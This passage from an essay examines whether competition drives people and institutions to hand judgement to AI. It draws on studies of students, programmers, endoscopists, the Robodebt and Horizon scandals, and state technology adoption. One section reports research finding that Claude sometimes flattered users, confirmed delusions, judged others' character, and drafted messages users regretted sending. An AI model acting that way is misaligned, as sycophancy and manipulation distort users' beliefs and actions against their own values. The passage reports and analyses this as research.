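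The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but Bastani and colleagues do not claim that the students who used it ended up ahead. These students more than doubled their performance in practice, and afterwards had roughly the same skills as classmates with a textbook.

Students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch", as the paper puts it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied the chatbot's wrong answers onto their practice sheets without understanding them. They also misjudged how much they had learned. This matters for any argument that people would notice the loss and correct it, because these students were in the best position to notice and apparently didn't.

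None of this required competition. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that students tend to treat such tools as a way to get homework done. But competition could affect which kind of chatbot they get. A company whose chatbot gave only hints might lose students to one whose chatbot gave answers, while a single school authority could require hints everywhere, if it cared what students could do on their own.

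### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Adults learning on the job may behave differently, since they presumably have more reason to want the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. (Shen did the work on a fellowship at the AI developer Anthropic, and Tamkin works there.)

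The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to each of two groups and gave everyone up to 35 minutes for two short coding tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. The AI group had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete and correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI.

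The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher on average. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives 17%. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 67% without AI and 50% with it. By the usual test, a gap this large would arise about once in a hundred experiments if AI made no difference. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, too small a difference to be reliable. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

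The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether participants could find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. People reviewing AI-written code would need this debugging skill.

The programmers received a flat fee of $150, so finishing early earned them nothing extra, though the researchers asked them to work as fast as they could. The pilot studies are better evidence of how tempting the assistant was, because some participants used AI with no competitor and against instructions. On the first recruitment platform that Shen and Tamkin tried, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers issued explicit warnings, about 25% still did.

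Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
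| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. So access to AI didn't prevent learning, but half of the group used it in ways associated with learning very little.

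We can't conclude that asking for explanations caused the better scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask about concepts may already be better or keener learners. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

Having AI write everything saved about two and a half minutes compared with asking it only about concepts. A programmer with no rival can easily spare that, but a firm loses that time on every task and with every employee, and its rivals might not lose it. Competition could therefore push more people towards the methods that teach them least. Still, 12 of these 24 people chose such methods without competition.

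### When AI helps people learn

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews further experiments, with mixed results. Fan and colleagues gave some of their 117 participants help from ChatGPT with an essay. This improved the essays but made no detectable difference to how much the writers learned. In a supervised experiment with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later.

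A larger set of trials from 2026, with 1,222 participants, found the reverse. AI improved people's performance while they had it but lowered their unaided performance afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 34th percentile.

How people used the AI helps reconcile these results. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people who asked for explanations gained the most, while people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. These comparisons, like those among Shen and Tamkin's six groups, depend on what participants chose to do. But Bastani and colleagues assigned students to hints or answers, and their result was consistent with these findings.

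All these experiments concern skills that people were trying to learn, so they apply better to the water office's new recruits than to its experienced engineers. Doctors who work with AI provide better evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have.

The loss of skill may also be harmless. Few people can navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone suffers for it. A low score on a Trio quiz doesn't matter if nobody ever needs to write Trio code by hand again. But the skill matters as long as people have to judge whether the AI's code is right, take over when it fails, or decide whether to trust its successor. Calling the loss harmless therefore assumes that the AI is reliable enough to need no checking, or that people have another way to check it.

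### Accepting wrong answers

People could learn less and still review carefully. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how carefully people check, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a cup and saucer cost £11 together and the cup costs £10 more than the saucer, how much is the saucer? Many people say £1, but the answer is 50p. Checking takes a few seconds and no special knowledge.

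In the first study, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven such questions. A chatbot built into the survey was available to 238 of them, and the other 121 worked alone. Instructions hidden from the participants made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. Nobody had to open the chatbot or follow its advice.

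People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and its advice was wrong, they followed the advice about four times out of five. People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly, while those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Those with access were also more confident, averaging 77% against 65% for those who worked alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

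Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out their own. It may be more reasonable than the name suggests. We can calculate from the three accuracy figures that access to the chatbot would raise the average score if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Ordinary chatbots do far better than that on short puzzles, and participants had no reason to suspect sabotage. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But people who defer with so little scrutiny have little protection if a good system starts giving bad answers.

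Two further studies varied the pressure on participants. The second study included 485 people, some with a limit of 30 seconds per question. The third included 450 people and gave some of them $0.20 and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, as well as telling them immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot's advice after consulting it:

| Condition | People | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
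|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with access to the chatbot | 238 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 257 | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 228 | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 212 | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 238 | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Of these conditions, the 30-second time limit most resembles pressure from a competitor. Shaw and Nave expected it to make people rely on the chatbot more, but people with the limit consulted it on 49.9% of questions, against 53.9% for people without one. This is weak evidence about competition, because typing a question uses up some of the 30 seconds. In a company where AI saves hours, a deadline could make people rely on it more.

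A bonus and feedback led people to reject wrong advice more than twice as often, and raised their accuracy when the chatbot was faulty from 30.7% to 45.5%. But they still followed most of the wrong advice, even though they had learned within seconds that some of it was wrong. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Competition can give people both quick feedback on their AI and a reason to check it. A trading firm whose AI makes poor predictions loses money quickly, and its owners have a strong reason to find out why. An authority with no rivals may never get such feedback, or may get it only after decades. Removing competitors could therefore make people check their AI less when decisions have fast, measurable results. Competition would not help much with the thirty-year groundwater plan, because competitors wouldn't reveal its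 mistakes quickly either.

People also varied a great deal in how much they relied on AI. In the second study, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and the quality of its advice did not significantly affect these participants' accuracy. Participants who trusted AI more used the chatbot more and followed it more often when it was wrong. An institution with a few sceptics among its reviewers would presumably catch more errors than these averages suggest, if it listened to them.

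Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports a much broader claim by Shaw and Nave, that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Participants' answers to seven puzzles can't establish that. The participants had no expertise to protect, no responsibility for anyone else, and almost no consequences to face for a wrong answer. An engineer whose mistake could flood a town has better reasons to check AI proposals, although she may also receive hundreds of them a week, nearly all correct.

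### The price of control

Economists have found that people often resist delegation. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played a game. One member of each pair had the authority to choose between projects and could keep it or pass it to the other. People often kept their authority when they would have earned more by giving it up. Those in control also put more effort into the decision than was worthwhile, while many subordinates put in too little.

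This could mean that people enjoy being in charge. But they might also have misjudged the odds, distrusted their partner or disliked risk. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for separating the value of control itself from these other motives:

1. A participant holds the right to make a decision that affects her pay. She states how much effort another person would have to promise before she would delegate it.
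2. At that point, she is indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Each option now amounts to a gamble with known prizes and probabilities.
3. Later, the experimenters show her the same two gambles without any decision attached, and ask how much certain money each is worth to her.
4. If she values the gamble from delegating more highly, the difference is what she was willing to give up to stay in control.

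Suppose a participant is indifferent between keeping control and delegating. When she values the same two gambles without control attached, she puts the one from keeping control at 50 and the one from delegating at 57 (invented numbers). Being in charge is therefore worth 7 to her. Her attitude to risk can't explain the gap, because it affects both valuations. Bartling and colleagues found that most of their participants valued control in this way.

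The other person in that experiment was human, so the result might not apply to machines. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) give a reason to think it does. They tested three possible motives in France and Japan: a desire for power, for independence from other people, and for self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. Someone who relies on a machine also gives up self-reliance, even though they aren't depending on another person.

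In a more direct test, *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let the same participants delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of AI may mostly be a general wish to decide for oneself. If so, people who hesitate to hand a task to a colleague might be slightly less reluctant to hand it to a machine.

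The reluctance isn't universal. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers have recently disputed the idea that people hesitate by default to let machines decide. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises an experiment in which people chose between lotteries and could delegate the choice. From the start, most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm designed to choose as they would have, based on their earlier decisions.

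Whether people sacrifice results to keep control in practice depends on how much better the AI is and whether they have rivals. Suppose the head of an organisation would give up 15% of its results to keep making the main decisions herself (this figure is also invented). If AI would improve the results by 30%, she hands the decisions over, with or without a competitor. If AI would improve them by only 10%, she would prefer to keep the decisions. She can do so for as long as she likes if she has no rivals, but a company competing against rivals that have all delegated, and whose results are 10% better, may not survive.

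So a single controller could act on the wish for control, while a competing firm often couldn't. But the wish probably protects only the person who has it. A ruler who enjoys making decisions has no similar reason to let other people keep making theirs. Inside an institution, the official who does the tedious work may have no say in whether to delegate it, and the minister who decides may never have done it. The experiments measure individuals' preferences when small sums of money are at stake, so they can't show how far those preferences would persist in a ministry.

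### Keeping the decision and giving up the judgement

People who pay to keep a decision and people who copy a chatbot's answer seem to want opposite things, but this may be because they are giving up different things. Participants who delegated in the games about authority lost the right to decide, but those in Shaw and Nave's experiments could ignore the chatbot and typed every answer themselves, so they kept that right.

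If this explanation is right, the wish for control is a poor defence against gradual disempowerment, because a person can satisfy it by keeping the final say while accepting nearly everything the system proposes. The engineer in the water office who still signs each release is in this position, and the chatbot users' higher confidence suggests that she might feel more in control than before. Mitelut and colleagues' warning that the feeling of control is unreliable applies to her too.

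These experiments don't test the explanation, because the two kinds also differ in their tasks, stakes and participants. A direct test would give everyone the same AI and the same decisions, and vary only whether accepting the AI's help meant giving up the right to reject its advice. If people resisted full delegation but accepted almost all of the advice, laws that only guarantee a human the final decision would protect very little.

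### An experiment that varies the rivals

Bastani and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Shaw and Nave all show that people delegate thinking without a competitor forcing them to. Since these studies never varied competition, we can't learn from their results how much more people would have delegated with a competitor. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) studies a decision that firms normally make with rivals in mind. Pricing would be a good setting for measuring the effect of competition if some participants made the same decision without rivals.

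One such experiment could work as follows. Participants each run a small simulated business for several weeks. In every round they can make its decisions themselves, ask an AI for advice or delegate entirely. Careful use of the AI takes longer than accepting whatever it proposes, and total delegation causes a small loss that appears only much later. The researchers randomly assign people to one of four conditions:

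| Condition | How it works | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Each person's pay depends only on her own business | Delegation from effort, trust and taste |
| Shared loss | Each delegation also reduces the pay of everyone in the group | The added temptation when others bear most of the damage |
| Elimination | As in the first condition, but the least profitable business in each group closes at regular intervals | The added pressure to delegate or disappear |
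| One decision-maker | As with the shared loss, but one person decides for all the businesses and receives a share of their combined profit | Whether unified control restores caution |

All four conditions would need the same average pay for decisions of the same quality. Otherwise, a difference between conditions might be due to the size of the reward rather than the presence of rivals. Participants would also need the same information about the AI's record. If only those with rivals could see how well others did by delegating, competition would affect what participants knew as well as what they stood to lose.

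If 40% of people delegated fully when alone and 70% did so under the threat of elimination, competition would account for 30 percentage points, and the other 40 would remain without it. If the figures were 5% and 70%, the case for ending competition would be much stronger. Competition could also reduce full delegation, because people who risk losing their business might check the AI more carefully than people who risk nothing.

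Halfway through the experiment, the researchers could remove the rivals from some groups and change nothing else. If people then took their decisions back, it would mean that competition had kept them delegating. If they left the AI in charge, it would mean that delegation had become a habit or that they no longer trusted themselves to do without it. A final round without AI would show which explanation was right, because people who could still run the business well would have kept the skill and just stopped using it.

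Even this experiment would leave out much of what happens in an institution, where staff retire, budgets shrink and the person who delegates a task may not be the one who loses the skill. Researchers could include some of this by replacing a few participants in each group every week and letting the newcomers learn only from those who remained. This would show whether a group with no rivals trains its newcomers to run the business or only to operate the AI.

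## Automated systems in use where no competitor forced them

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest substitute is to study cases where people came to rely on automated systems even though no rival was about to overtake them. Some competition usually remains, so in each case we have to ask who might have been competing with whom.

### People who ask a chatbot how to live

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

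They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or, if she is short of time and asks it to draft her public comment, the draft could misstate her position even though she still understands and values the forest.

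Situational disempowerment differs from losing influence over society. A prisoner with few choices can be empowered in this sense if he sees his situation clearly and acts on his own values. Losing a skill counts as situational disempowerment only if the person needs it to perceive, judge or act well. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

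A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

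| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Most common way it happened | Usual course of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | The AI agreed flatteringly with what the user already thought | The distortion escalated |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | The AI passed judgement on somebody's character | It stayed about the same |
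| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | The AI wrote complete scripts for the user to follow | It stayed about the same |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases.

The potential to disempower users varied widely by topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and on society and culture, and below 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

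Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These are probably undercounts, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell Claude.

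The researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the increase took months. Users may also have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

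Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to the average conversation. Ratings fell well below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs. A developer might therefore learn about bad scripts from user complaints, but probably not about flattery that people believe.

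Most of this use doesn't depend on competition. Users nearly always asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and seldom pushed back. A woman who asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative wouldn't fall behind anyone if she worked it out with a friend instead. But some users did have rivals, such as those who asked for interview answers and application letters. A man who sends scripted messages to a woman he has just met may also be competing with other men who do the same. The published rates don't separate users who had rivals from those who didn't.

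Developers compete too, and one that trains its AI on users' ratings might teach it to give more of what users later regret. To test a version of this worry, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's *preference models* choose among them. Developers often train with these models, which score possible answers by how much people would like them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average answer. This is only one company's model, but the result suggests that users' own wishes, which a developer without rivals would also face, may explain more of the pattern than the training does.

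Sharma and colleagues appeal to competition when they connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. They expect that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with autonomous AI. If these teams outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, even though their work expresses values that their human members don't hold, a growing share of economic and cultural work will drift away from human values. On this account, a single user can drift from her own values without any competition, but it takes competition to spread the effect through the economy.

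They also describe a route to disempowerment without competition. Someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and those circumstances shape her next decision. Over the years, she may end up with a life far from the one she wanted. This explains how individuals could lose control of their lives. For the same to happen to society, many users would have to err in roughly the same direction, as in Mitelut and colleagues' simulations, and nobody can tell from separate transcripts whether they do.

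### Doctors without their AI

Studies of endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, test whether experts lose skills they already have. These doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. A higher rate means fewer later cancers and deaths, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which introduces a Norwegian trial on skill loss. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

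Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

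A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, although the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to use AI, so something else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the season, might explain the drop. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The review treats the finding as an early signal, and it found no other direct evidence on whether doctors who are used to AI perform worse without it.

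Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to waiting for a marker on the screen may look less carefully when the system is off, and recover within a week. A longer study could distinguish this from real deskilling by following the same doctors after the centre removed the system.

The study provides little evidence about why hospitals adopt AI. The four centres belonged to a research network, which may have influenced them more than any rivalry, but hospitals also compete for patients and prestige. The study is more useful as evidence about what happens after adoption, when a doctor can come to rely on the system whether or not a nearby hospital has one.

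A health authority with no rivals could require doctors to do a certain share of examinations without AI. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the AI helps. Randomised trials led doctors to expect higher detection rates, but more recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on the benefit. Regular practice without the AI does patients little harm if the AI adds little, but if it adds a lot, some patients in every practice session will leave with adenomas it would have caught. The authority may well decide that the practice isn't worth those missed adenomas.

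### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had no competitor, and welfare recipients couldn't take their claims elsewhere. From 2015 to 2019, it ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which demanded repayment from people the department suspected it had overpaid.

The department had long compared the income that people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches by looking at the file, ringing the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department sent people a figure and told them to explain it online. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed that the annual total was right, the system spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

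In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She declares everything correctly. Her annual income of A$15,600 averages A$600 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The system therefore treats her as having earned A$600 in each fortnight she was out of work, and wrongly calculates that she owes money. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight so that they would get help when they had no income.

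A royal commission, an official inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated the Robodebt scheme in 2022 and 2023. It heard 115 witnesses and considered 1,092 submissions, according to *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* in the Australian technology magazine *Information Age*. The commission's overview, which a law blog reproduced as *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), attributes the reliance on automation to the search for savings. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package made up mainly of Robodebt. Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters.

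Officials had evidence of the problem before they began. The department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff had worked out by hand, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Government lawyers advised the same year that averaging might not be lawful. Officials responded by removing the word "averaging" from their proposal, and the cabinet approved the scheme based on a document that didn't mention its central method. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people never responded, which meant that most cases would be decided by averaging.

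Recipients could not easily check the demands. The notices didn't explain the calculation. People had to document earnings from as long as five years before, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had once reviewed in a year.

Within months, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably false debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The department insisted that its method had not changed and defended averaging as a "last resort", while ministers responded aggressively in the media. Officials withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, and explained it away when he pressed them. They later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. When a tribunal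 ruled against averaging in individual cases, the department corrected those cases but kept using the method in others. The rulings were not public, so few people could see the pattern.

In early 2017, the department put a person back into the process by requiring a manual step before the system applied an average. The scheme lasted nearly three more years. A reviewer could catch a misspelt employer's name, but the review did not address the main fault as long as the instructions were to use averages.

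Two welfare recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. The government's most senior legal adviser concluded in September 2019 that averages alone couldn't establish a debt, and in November the government stopped raising debts this way. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion in debts. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) estimates that the scheme, which was meant to save money, ended up costing A$565 million. AIhub adds that it cost so much only because the people affected and their advocates fought for years. If they had given up, the government would have kept counting the false debts as savings.

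Voters played a smaller part than the courts, which had ended Robodebt before the 2022 election. The governing coalition won the May 2019 election while the scheme was running. It lost in 2022 to a party that had promised the inquiry, according to the new prime minister's statement (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*), so that election helped Australians find out what had happened.

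Robodebt was much simpler than modern AI. The royal commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called it a system of business rules that could not go beyond specific, defined actions. Its simplicity made it easier to expose. A law professor could explain the flaw in a paragraph, and anyone with the right payslips could prove it. If a learning system had estimated each debt from hundreds of facts about a person, no single payslip would have shown whether the debt was correct.

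The government still controlled its software, however. Ministers could have stopped it on any day, and human officials misled the cabinet. Robodebt shows that an organisation with no competitor can impose a harmful system on people and defend it for years, but it is much weaker evidence that those in charge would lose control themselves.

### Horizon

Britain's Post Office scandal lasted far longer. The Post Office belongs to the state, and independent sub-postmasters run most of its branches under contract. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu. The project had begun as a plan to pay welfare benefits by card and reduce fraud. When the welfare ministry withdrew, the Post Office kept the system to replace paper accounts in its thousands of branches.

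Horizon had faults that could make money appear to be missing. Sub-postmasters could see that their accounts didn't balance, but they had no access to the records that would have shown why. Their contracts made them responsible for losses, so many used their savings or borrowed from relatives to cover shortfalls that may never have existed. Helpline staff often told those who rang that nobody else was having problems.

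The Post Office also had the power to prosecute. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases. The courts of England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held nearly all such evidence. Each conviction made it more tempting to deny faults in Horizon, because admitting a fault in one case would have cast doubt on the others.

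The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, while the Post Office kept saying its data was accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

The magazine *Computer Weekly* published sub-postmasters' accounts in 2009, but the turning point came in 2019, when 555 claimants led by Alan Bates won in the High Court. The judge found that the original version of Horizon was not robust, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal costs and the company that had financed their case. In 2021 the Court of Appeal began to quash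 convictions in larger numbers. A television drama made the scandal a national political issue in January 2024, and within five months Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more convictions.

Competition explains little of this. The Post Office had rivals in some services, such as bill payments, and governments wanted it to lose less money, but no other business was threatening to overtake it by relying more heavily on faulty accounts. A rival network might have helped, because sub-postmasters could have moved to it and compared its accounts with Horizon's.

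Courts convicted innocent sub-postmasters on the strength of Horizon's data for about fifteen years. Other judges exposed the data as unreliable after the claimants had found one another and obtained the money to demand the technical records. A single world authority could allow independent courts and a free press, and would then probably discover some of its mistakes. If it did not allow them, people wrongly convicted as the sub-postmasters were might stay in prison.

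Robodebt and Horizon show that harmful reliance can happen without a competitor, but we can't infer from them how often it does. These two cases are famous because people exposed them. Public bodies also use many automated systems that work well, and perhaps some harmful ones that nobody has noticed.

### Is budget pressure competition under another name?

Robodebt began as a way to save money, so someone who thinks competition drives everything could argue, and be partly right, that the pressure on the budget was a form of competition from the start.

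Competition, as defined at the start, requires that an actor who holds back loses ground to others who don't. A tight budget alone doesn't meet this definition, since even a world government would have one. If the Department of Human Services had kept its human reviewers, no other welfare department would have taken its clients.

But people did compete over the savings. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, officials were under intense pressure and knew how much the savings mattered to the government. The results of the 2015 pilot may never have reached the head of the department, and the summary gives fear of delivering bad news as one possible reason. An official who insisted on legal advice could expect to do worse than a colleague who got the measure through. The department was also reluctant to share its plans with the ministry responsible for welfare policy. The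 governing parties later included further rounds of savings in their election promises, so rivalry with the opposition also mattered.

A treaty between states would leave all these kinds of competition in place, as would a monopoly on advanced AI. A single controller that abolished elections would end the rivalry between parties, but officials would still compete for promotion, and would probably fear the person at the top more. Abolishing elections would also remove a reason for an opposition to promise an inquiry. If budget pressure counts as competition, then ending the race between developers or states doesn't end competition.

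A controller could choose to ease the pressure by promoting officials who report problems, or by paying for human review without demanding that it save money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations of this general kind. They include publishing the rules behind automated decisions, attaching legal advice to budget proposals, and considering setting up a body to audit automated systems for fairness, none of which requires an agreement with another country.

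The reforms made after Robodebt may not be enough. Terry Carney assesses them in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney is a law professor and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped to prompt new legal advice in 2018. He thinks the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm from automated decisions. The commissioner wrote that preventing a repetition would depend on the will of the government of the day, which is a weak safeguard because the government at the time had wanted Robodebt.

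Budget pressure also failed to end the scheme quickly. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions, and it became clear that the scheme would never produce the promised savings. A company in a competitive market might have dropped the product when the losses appeared. The department could carry on because its clients had nowhere else to go and taxpayers covered the cost. The lack of competitors probably helped the mistake last, though it didn't cause it.

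### Why AI developers can't settle the question

AI developers are close to the opposite case, because they compete intensely and delegate work to AI quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share, so the figure depends partly on their judgement.

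Competition could explain this rise, since a laboratory that had people do all its research would presumably fall behind, whereas the Australian welfare department could have kept its officers for as long as it liked. But the rise could also have other causes. Anthropic's models improved during those six months, and people hand over more work to a system that does it better. Researchers may enjoy being rid of tedious tasks. They also understand these tools unusually well and can often check the results by running an experiment, which is harder with a welfare decision.

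All of these changed together or were present throughout, and the published figure is for a single company. To isolate the effect of competition, we would need to compare two developers with equally good models, one with close rivals and one without, or, failing that, observe a developer that lost its rivals while its models stayed the same. The pauses some developers announced in 2026 do not provide either comparison, because they followed safety problems and left the rivals in place.

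Comparing Anthropic with the Post Office doesn't help either, because although one delegated much faster than the other, they also differed in their technology, their staff and the work they handed over. If Anthropic's competitors closed tomorrow, its researchers would have less reason to hurry, but they would still have the same system. We can't tell from the rise to 26% how many of them would go back to doing the work themselves.

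## Historical data on competition between states

No leading AI developer has yet lost all its rivals, so we can't directly compare AI development with and without competition. The strength of competition between states has varied for centuries, however, so historical data can partly replace that comparison. According to Dafoe's theory, states adopt technology faster when they compete harder. According to Duvenaud's account of democracy, rulers under such pressure also invest more in their people. If both are right, a treaty that ended the rivalry would slow the adoption of AI but also remove a reason to look after the population.

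### Twenty technologies over two centuries

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) tested the prediction about technology with more than 90,000 observations from the past two centuries. They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors, lorries, electricity and computers, in nearly 160 countries. For each country and year, they calculated the growth rate of units per person, such as kilometres of railway line or tractors. They stopped following a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most. Otherwise, a country that sent fewer telegrams because it had telephones would have seemed to be falling behind.

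It is hard to observe how intensely states compete, so Milner and Solstad measured how concentrated power was, on the theory that states compete harder when power is spread more evenly. A standard dataset gives each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *π* is a state's share and *n* is the number of states, the concentration index is

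√[(sum of all *π*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The index is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. If one of five states had 60% of the resources and the others had 10% each, the index would be 0.5. In the real data, it stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

States adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. At the average concentration of 0.28, technology use grew by 4.26% a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24, growth was about 5.6% a year, nearly a third faster. Comparable changes in regime type, civil war or war between states made less difference.

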